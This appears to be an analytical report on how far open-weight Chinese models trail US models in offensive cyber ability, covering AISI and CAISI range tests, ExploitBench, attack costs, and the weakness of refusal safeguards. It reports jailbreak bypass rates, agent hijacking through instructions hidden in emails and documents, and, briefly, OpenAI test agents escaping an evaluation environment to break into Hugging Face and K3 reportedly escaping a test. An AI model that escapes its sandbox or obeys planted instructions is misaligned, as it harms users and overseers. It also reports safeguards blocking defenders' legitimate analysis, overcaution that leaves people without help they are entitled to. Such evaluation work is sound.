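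The lag also depends on public release dates, which imperfectly record when a capability first existed. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. This applies to both closed and open developers, so the true lag between them could be longer or shorter than the lag between public releases. A developer can also improve a model without renaming it. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three.

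A lag measured at release also goes out of date. On the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The same happened to GLM-5.2, which was several weeks old when AISI published its estimate.

Other evidence supports the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. CAISI also found the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, using a different set of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it on a general index with GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3 is closer to AISI's range result, although it comes from a different cyber index.

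The evidence that the lag has narrowed since 2025 is weaker. On the narrow tasks, the lags of just over four months and five months are clearly below the earlier range of six to ten months. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4-Pro at least that far, both consistent with the earlier range. AISI has not published the 2025 results or named the models it tested, so outsiders can't check whether it made the earlier comparison in the same way. AISI's results therefore support the claim that the gap has narrowed in individual hacking skills, but they don't establish that it has narrowed in carrying out a whole attack.

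### Why GLM-5.2 may have stalled

AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. The cause could be a missing hacking skill or poor planning over a long attack.

Poor planning could stall a model even when it can perform the next step. For example, it might find a password on one machine early in the attack and need it many steps later on another, after exploring other machines, trying several things that failed and collecting a long record of commands and results. It will stall if it fails to recall the password or keeps returning to an approach that has already failed.

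The narrow tasks give some reason to suspect that planning explains the wider gap on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on those tasks at all four levels of difficulty, so it seems to have many of the same skills when it can use them one at a time. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the wider gap fits the idea that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. That is possible, but two models on one range are weak evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells proprietary models.

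A missing hacking skill could still be the cause. The narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires, and the step after 11 may need one that they don't test. AISI has seen before that a stall can be misleading. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's range Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network.

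Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12, with the passwords and access it would have gained by then but without the long record of earlier work. If it then made good progress, planning would be the more likely problem. AISI reported no such test in July.

An attacker could make up for a model's weak planning fairly easily. A person with modest skills could keep notes for the model, tell it to abandon a dead end or restart it from the last successful step, whereas supplying a missing hacking technique would take an expert. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

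### What the tests cost

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At developers' advertised prices in July 2026, a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run.

Those prices are for tokens used, whether or not the attack succeeds, and V4-Pro made less progress than the other models. AISI therefore also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while in the other pair Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. This comparison is fairer, but it excludes tasks that either model failed at least once, and those are probably harder.

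The two sets of prices are hard to reconcile. At the average price per token of an Opus run on the range, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, far less than the $12 to $15 that AISI reports per task. The per-task figures may cover several attempts or a larger token limit. Agents on a range may also spend more of their tokens rereading earlier work, which providers often discount. AISI doesn't explain the difference, so the ratios between models are more useful than the dollar amounts.

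AISI notes that it calculated these costs from the developers' own prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ. An attacker who rented servers to run a private copy of V4-Pro and avoid the developer's monitoring could pay much more than $1.19 per run, especially if the servers stood idle part of the time.

Even $85 is much less than the cost of the roughly 20 hours a human expert would need for the same attack, so price alone would hardly stop someone from attacking a single valuable target. Low prices matter more for attacks on many targets. Trying 1,000 networks would cost about $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro, if each took one full run. Cheap retries also help when a model succeeds only occasionally, but not when it gets stuck at the same point every time.

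### The time defenders have

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. If the lag is four months, a company that takes six months to repair its systems will not finish before open-weight models reach the same capability.

This use of the lag involves a prediction that AISI's method can't provide. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a backward-looking question (how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model) from a forward-looking one (how long open models will take to match today's best closed model). Defenders need to answer the second, but only the first can already be measured.

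*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag as the time between a closed model passing a certain score and an open model passing the same score. By July 2026, an open model had reached the level of Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. None had yet reached the level of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had appeared in April, so the lag at that level was still unknown.

Those models seemed likely to be harder to match. On the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released only a week earlier, had a rate of 48.6%. AISI said that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat such jumps. In December, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

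AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend, so the difference in July was probably larger.

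Defenders can use the time mostly for familiar measures. AISI recommends regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging, which are especially useful against models that have so far succeeded only on weakly defended networks. The ranges in the July comparison had no active defenders, so a model that reaches step 11 there might get less far in a company whose security team is watching.

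Defenders' early access to a strong model is not enough if repairs reach users slowly. In open-source software, a repair is often visible in the public code before the updated program is available. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw, then exploit it against users who have not yet received the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

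## The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities on 23 July, while the model was still available only as a hosted service. They found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but well below the best US models.

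The result was surprising given K3's reputation for coding. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had reported that developers in a blind test preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

### How hosting limited the tests

According to NIST, AISI and CAISI ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of how K3 was hosted. NIST doesn't explain how the hosting limited the tests. Secrecy is one likely concern, since Moonshot could have seen any private test problems. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the two bodies did run The Last Ones, AISI's own cyber range. Speed or usage limits on the service may also have limited the testing.

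The published results come from that range and from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. They don't cover AISI's narrow tasks, which had supplied most of the evidence for its estimate of the open-weight lag, or K3's abilities outside cyber. CAISI's 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber, according to NIST.

NIST updated the assessment on 12 August but didn't list the changes. The main scores match those that news outlets reported in July, and the updated page still describes the release of the weights as upcoming. The update therefore doesn't seem to have added any test of the downloadable model.

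AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro once the weights were out. Its list of publications up to 26 October contains no such test, and the Kimi model it published results for in December was K3.1 Pro. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a retest either. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick in August about press reports of a block on CAISI's model assessments. It is unknown whether any of this affected plans for K3.

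### The ExploitBench ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a format for compiled programs) in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is hard to exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version then in use, even if the flaw is already public.

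For each flaw, the model gets a short description, V8's source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no example of an attack. It can then edit and run code for up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

Most earlier benchmarks recorded only success or failure, and often counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead defined 16 milestones in five stages:

1. Reaching the flawed code (two milestones).
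2. Triggering the flaw, for example by crashing V8 (three).
3. Gaining controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a fenced-off region meant to contain the damage from such flaws (four). The model might learn to read a chosen location there, or to pass off a forged object as a real one.
4. Escaping the sandbox (five). The model has to find out where parts of the program sit in memory, and then read and write memory anywhere in the program.
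5. Taking control (two). The model first has to redirect the program to an address of the grader's choosing and then achieve ACE by running its own code.

A program checks each milestone without relying on the model's account. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. For ACE, the exploit has to rename part of the running program with a random string, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. An exploit must work in three rounds with different random values, so a model can't earn credit by pasting in a memory address that worked once. 429 submissions contained fixed addresses and earned no credit for them. Models can still benefit from having read about these flaws in training, because the flaws and some write-ups are public.

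In May 2026, Lee and Brumley published results for nine models. The table shows five of them. For each stage, it gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached at least one milestone, counting the best of three attempts. The table splits the last stage in two.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
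| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Escaped the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Achieved ACE | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved ACE in these runs. GPT-5.5 also achieved it on one flaw, but only when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own agent harness. They used the public versions of every model except Mythos Preview, so ordinary safeguards may have held some of them back.

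Even an exploit that achieves ACE on this benchmark falls short of a finished attack. Lee and Brumley ran V8 in a small test program instead of a complete browser, and they did not measure whether an exploit would work reliably on other versions or evade detection.

### The scores

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place. Every row of the US column except the last shows an average for the models NIST calls the most cyber-capable.

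| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws with ACE, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | – | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

NIST doesn't define the percentage score. If it is the share of all possible milestones, K3 reached on average about five of the 16 per flaw, GLM-5.2 about four and the US models about twelve. Five milestones are enough to reach the flawed code and trigger the flaw in every way the benchmark recognises. K3's results probably varied, with some progress inside the sandbox on some flaws and no crash on others.

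AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off and did not name the leading ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 are probably among them, because they led AISI's range results that month. An average for the best few models doesn't show how K3 would compare with a US model just below that group, or with the best US model from a few months earlier.

K3's average of 17 steps on The Last Ones puts it just above Opus 4.6, which was released a little over five months earlier, in February, and averaged 16. That gap is within AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in its first test in April. US models improved so much in the spring that K3 can be only five months behind and still be "significantly below" the best of them, as NIST puts it.

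K3's results also varied widely around that average. One of its ten runs covered all 32 steps, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15.

### How much the small samples support

Suppose K3 has the same probability *p* of finishing the range in every run. The chance of at least one success in ten runs is then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

and the chance of at most one success is

$$(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^{9}$$

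A standard 95% interval includes every value of *p* for which both chances are at least 2.5%. The first drops to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and the second when *p* is about 45%. One success in ten therefore fits both a model that almost never finishes the attack and one that finishes it nearly half the time.

The same calculation gives 26% to 88% for a model with six successes and 35% to 93% for one with seven. Both ranges overlap with K3's, but the models are still unlikely to be equally good. K3 and the model with seven successes finished eight of 20 runs between them. If they were equally likely to finish a run, K3 would have had at most one of those eight successes only about 1% of the time. For the model with six successes, the figure is about 3%. The best US models were almost certainly more reliable than K3, but ten runs per model are too few to show by how much.

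If K3's true success rate for ACE is *p*, its chance of failing on all 41 flaws is (1 − *p*)⁴¹, which drops to 2.5% when *p* is just under 9%. The true rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 9%, still far below the US average of 49%. But zero out of 41 doesn't show that K3 can never achieve ACE. A model that could fully exploit one such flaw in 50 would still score zero on this test 44% of the time, and an attacker could keep trying other flaws until one worked.

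The 9% upper limit also applies only to flaws like these. Software with weaker protection than V8 is easier to exploit, and ExploitBench does not estimate K3's success rate on such software.

CAISI nevertheless used ExploitBench alone to place K3 on its overall scale of cyber ability, which it calculates with a method based on item response theory. The other models' scores came from more tasks covering more kinds of hacking. NIST acknowledges that K3's score has a wider margin of error as a result. The wider margin accounts for luck on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is worse at browser exploits than at other kinds of hacking. If it is, the overall score understates its cyber ability.

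### Why K3 wrote code better than exploits

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, reports a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 was a few points behind both. Some of Moonshot's comparisons may favor K3. It beat Fable 5 by seven points on SWE-Marathon, but Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot says may have lowered its score. Even so, the coding results show no gap like the one on ExploitBench.

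There may be less to explain than it seems. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were strong coding models in May, and neither escaped V8's sandbox in the standard test. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) found a similar barrier in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core programs that control everything else on a computer. Its 45 tasks require an agent to turn a known flaw into a precise effect, such as writing a given value to a given address. Without an example attack to start from, the best combination of model and harness, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. Agents often crashed the kernel but got no further. Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, solved two tasks when given an example attack and none without.

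So good coding scores are a poor guide to exploit writing, for US models as well as Chinese ones. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was the first model to achieve ACE in large numbers, and a model about five months behind the frontier in July would have been at the level of the models before it. This lag would explain K3's zero without anything unusual in its training, but not why K3 had caught up so much further in coding.

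The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at writing exploits than at ordinary programming. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar accusation about K3 and Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, K3 would have learned plenty about ordinary programming from them but little about writing exploits.

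The scores fit the distillation idea, but they would also fit a model that is some months behind. The Decoder treats the results as support for distillation because the US models showed their full skill only with safeguards off. This shows that the skill would have been hard to copy through the public service, but it doesn't show that Moonshot copied anything else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose performance is not usually attributed to distillation from Claude, got stuck at the same sandbox. A proper test would need Moonshot's training data, or at least two versions of K3, one trained with the disputed material and one without.

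There is even less evidence that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3's hacking skills. Moonshot later said it had done so for K3.1 Pro, but the K3 information page makes no such claim. The page says that Moonshot's internal coding benchmark includes cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that the company considered some security skill part of good coding. K3 also attempted the attacks that AISI and CAISI set it. This doesn't support the idea that Moonshot reduced its skills, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a developer could remove skills without teaching a model to refuse.

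The testers' set-up could also have lowered K3's scores. Moonshot says that K3 needs all its earlier reasoning passed back to it at every step, and that it works best in the company's own harness, Kimi Code. A harness that discarded this reasoning would force K3 to reconstruct its plans repeatedly during a long attack. NIST doesn't describe the harness or the ExploitBench turn limit that the two bodies used for K3. AISI has acknowledged that it slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and the same may be true of K3.

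K3's coding results give some reason to doubt that the harness mattered much. It scored 67.5% on DeepSWE in Kimi Code and 67.3% in a simple public harness. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, it scored slightly higher in Claude Code than in Kimi Code.

The token limit is more likely to have held K3 back on The Last Ones than on ExploitBench. K3's nine incomplete runs on The Last Ones might have gone further with more than 100 million tokens, but NIST doesn't report how many of them reached the limit. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, which suggests the limit wasn't the main obstacle. When they added prompts during the attempts to keep models on track, Kimi K2.6 controlled memory inside the sandbox on three flaws, up from none, but it still never escaped. Better elicitation might well have raised K3's 32%, but producing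 20 cases of ACE would have required a far larger improvement.

Independent testing after the weights were released supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of a copy that the security company hosted itself. K3 solved several short tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which closed models had first succeeded only in early 2026. But it solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real software. Irregular published no success rates, so its results can't be compared with the 32%, but they make it unlikely that Moonshot's hosting explains the whole gap.

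Of these explanations, a general lag of several months needs the fewest extra assumptions, but imperfect elicitation probably also contributed to the gap. AISI or CAISI could have measured elicitation's contribution by running the downloaded model in several harnesses with different limits.

### How officials and the press summarised it

Summaries of the assessment could emphasize either that K3 was far behind US models or that it had carried out a complete network attack by itself. AISI's one-line summary on its website mentions only the gap, stating that K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also led with the gap and presented it as a challenge to anxiety in Washington about Chinese open models.

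Small changes in wording altered the meaning of some numbers. Shen and The Decoder both reported that leading US models achieved ACE on 20 tasks but left out the words "on average", which makes it sound as if every model had exploited the same 20 flaws. The Decoder also wrote that a 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the probability of solving a task by ten, when it multiplies the odds by ten. It reported CAISI's comparison of US and Chinese models over time without the warning that K3's place in it came from a single benchmark.

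TechInformed led with the completed attack, then explained that the range had no defenders and that one success in ten gave little idea of how reliably K3 would perform against real companies. It also included the warning about using a single benchmark and reported that the US models had run without their usual safeguards.

In his letter to Lutnick, Khanna quoted a different part of the assessment, the finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits and attacks. He also cited reports that K3 had later escaped from a test environment and estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind. He did not mention that K3 never reached ACE on ExploitBench, or that it got little more than half as far as the leading US models on the range.

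The summaries that stressed the gap between K3 and better US models left out findings that matter more to companies with small, weakly defended networks. K3 was apparently the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones in AISI's tests, and NIST concluded that it could attack such networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

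## Safeguards against misuse in GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models

Chinese developers train their models to refuse some requests, but in outside tests during 2026 this training seldom hindered offensive cyber work. The best-documented case is GLM-5.2, which both CAISI and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested soon after Z.ai released it in June.

### Two tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either legitimate research or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged it to be only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in ability, but Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

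SaferAI therefore can't have a full cyber score for Opus 4.7, so the claim that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind that model on cyber must rest partly on other evidence. The claim is still plausible, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, and AISI found the same on its narrow tasks. Opus 4.7 did have the skill for such work, since it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts at AISI's expert tasks.

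Z.ai had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and how it will respond to them. The company did not answer questions from TechCrunch, the news site that reported SaferAI's results.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, although SaferAI's result could suggest that it has none. CAISI asked it 30 clearly malicious questions, on topics such as sabotage and evading security software, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and counted the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages per task.

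CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that are worded in an openly malicious way. ExploitBench tasks don't mention a victim, and security staff make the same requests to find out how serious a flaw is. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to ExploitBench than to CAISI's 30 questions, which would explain why SaferAI and CAISI got different results.

The ten tasks are a small sample, and all involve flaws in the same browser engine. By the calculation that gave K3's upper limit for ACE, zero refusals in ten tasks would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 31%, but SaferAI's result makes a rate that high unlikely.

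### DeepSeek's record since 2025

CAISI's September 2025 figures for DeepSeek were much worse. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the US models, according to NIST. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models, presumably because it covers more models or kinds of request. All these rates are for requests with a jailbreak attached, so they don't show how often the models answer malicious requests made plainly.

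The way CAISI ran the models may explain part of the gap. TechRepublic reports that CAISI used local copies of the models' weights. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. CAISI must have used those two through a hosted service, where the provider's filters may have blocked some requests.

A later test suggests that DeepSeek has made little progress against jailbreaks since its 2025 models. In *Security Stress Test*, the research non-profit FAR.AI reports that V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, including requests about cyberattacks. Testers acting as low-skill attackers got round the safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. CAISI and FAR.AI used different requests, so the rise from 94% to at least 98% isn't evidence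 that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse.

V4-Pro's few refusals in AISI's tests were mainly on reverse engineering tasks, and retrying overcame them. Occasional refusals are weak protection because a model's answers vary by chance. If a model refuses a task half the time, it will refuse five independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time.

CAISI's other 2025 finding was about agent hijacking, which endangers the model's own user. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

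GLM-5.2 did far better in 2026. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the US closed-weight models. The 2025 figure therefore describes Chinese models in general poorly.

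### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint test by AISI and CAISI. The testers presumably used Moonshot's hosted service, so any filters there didn't prevent these attempts either. NIST reports no test of K3 with openly malicious questions, so K3 might refuse those, as GLM-5.2 mostly did.

Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said these measures could distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised security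 testing.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Independent confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models like this one. The comparison with Claude is also limited, since a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the overall strength of their safeguards, and other attacks might succeed against Claude. Even so, a bypass rate of at least 64% with simple techniques is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description of several layers of protection.

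### Which safeguards survive publication

Of the three protections that Z.ai described for GLM-5.3, only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and answers | The developer runs and updates it | Absent unless the user adds it |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can act on signs of misuse | Absent |
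| Refusal training | Present, and the developer can improve it | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Still limits it, unless the user trains the model on the missing material |

Companies that host open-weight models for customers can add their own screening. The French developer Mistral has released a small open-weight classifier, Shieldstral, for this purpose, according to The Next Web. It helps a host that wants to prevent misuse, but an attacker with a private copy of a model can leave it out.

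Removing refusal training takes little expertise or money. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, so an attacker may only need to download a suitable one. For this reason, CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. It tested only prompts, not versions of the model without refusal training.

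Removing GLM-5.2's refusal training would probably help an attacker very little with writing exploits, because the model already attempts such tasks. It would help more with openly malicious questions.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Refusal training is easy to undo partly because it changes how a model responds to dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that bad actors can "trivially subvert" current safeguards on open-weight models.

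Developers can instead remove dangerous material from a model's training data, as Alibaba says it did with attack skills for Qwen4-Max. This is awkward for cyber because a programmer fixing a memory flaw has to understand how input can overwrite memory, and so does an attacker exploiting it. Removing too much of this material could make a model worse at writing safe code, but much of its attacking skill would remain if developers removed too little.

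Researchers disagree more about how much safeguards could improve than about whether current ones are weak. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that some existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks. AISI also thinks several strategies could do so, especially in combination, though it says no current approach guarantees safety. These strategies include training, auditing models and managing access to them, so they don't depend on inventing a safeguard that users can't remove.

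None of the tests of GLM-5.2, V4-Pro or K3 measured how much effort it would take to remove the models' safeguards. Such a test would matter most for a model that initially refused exploit-writing tasks.

### Tests with safeguards on and off

CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2, like the joint test of K3, compared Chinese models as released with US models that lacked the system-level safeguards of their public versions. Every model in the GLM-5.2 tests kept its refusal training.

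When CAISI tested safeguards in the same report, it left the US models' filters on, as the general public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, as someone with a downloaded copy would. Each set-up is fair for its purpose, but the same models can rank in opposite orders depending on which is used.

CAISI tested the US models with their filters off, so the results compare peak capability. In its July report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. Such scores are the right basis for estimating a capability lag. They also give some idea of what the developers and their approved partners can do now, and what a downloadable model may do later. If CAISI had left the filters on, every blocked request would have counted as a failure, and the US models might have seemed less skilled than GLM-5.2.

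Ordinary users can't use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. They can use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but the models' filters may stop the work partway. SaferAI ran into this problem with Opus 4.7 and couldn't finish its test. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% applies to ordinary users, because CAISI tested the version that anyone can download. Someone who can't get past the filters may therefore get more help with an exploit from GLM-5.2 than from a US model that scored almost twice as high.

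A skilled attacker falls between these two cases. A jailbreak may get a US model to start helping, but it has to keep working through hundreds of messages, and the provider may notice and close the account. The published capability scores don't measure how often that happens.

Some commentary on the K3 test mixes up the two questions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, cited the gap in ACE results between K3 and the best US models to suggest that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. K3's score of zero is relevant to the threat because anyone can now download the model, but the US models' average is much less relevant because a criminal can't sign up for a version of those models without safeguards.

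A human uplift trial measures more directly what people can do with a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials, which give one group access to a model and compare its results with those of a group without it. Adding a third group that uses the public version of a US model would show whether GLM-5.2 gives novices any help they can't already get. The CAISI and AISI tests of these Chinese models measured what the models did by themselves.

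### When closed models' safeguards fail or hinder defenders

Open and closed models differ less in what ordinary users can get from them if users can bypass the closed models' safeguards too. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two closed-weight US models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents over several turns, also found no clear divide between Chinese and American models. In what appear to be its cyberattack scenarios, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against both Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and 62% of the time against V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The sample may be very small, since two and five successes in eight scenarios would give these percentages. Several of the models were cheap, light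 versions, so the results may not apply to the companies' flagships.

A closed developer can fix a weakness for all its users at once, but this helps only if the developer does it. DeepSeek can also fix weaknesses in its own service, yet FAR.AI reports that anyone with access to V4-Pro's API could use the old jailbreak.

Strict safeguards can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from an evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and exploits. The company then used GLM-5.2 and finished in hours work that it says would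 usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that the first model Hugging Face tried came from a leading US company.

A security specialist at Suzu Labs described similar trouble, telling SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. These individual accounts don't establish how often filters block defenders' legitimate work, but Hugging Face's account is strong evidence that it can happen during a real emergency.

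Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle their argument, because the company had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, and few hospitals do.

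OpenAI and Anthropic try to help defenders by giving vetted users access to their most cyber-capable models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had helped its members find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a defender outside such a programme may not have time to apply once an attack has begun. Z.ai made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should also be available to smaller security teams and open-source software developers, Baptista and Chen reported.

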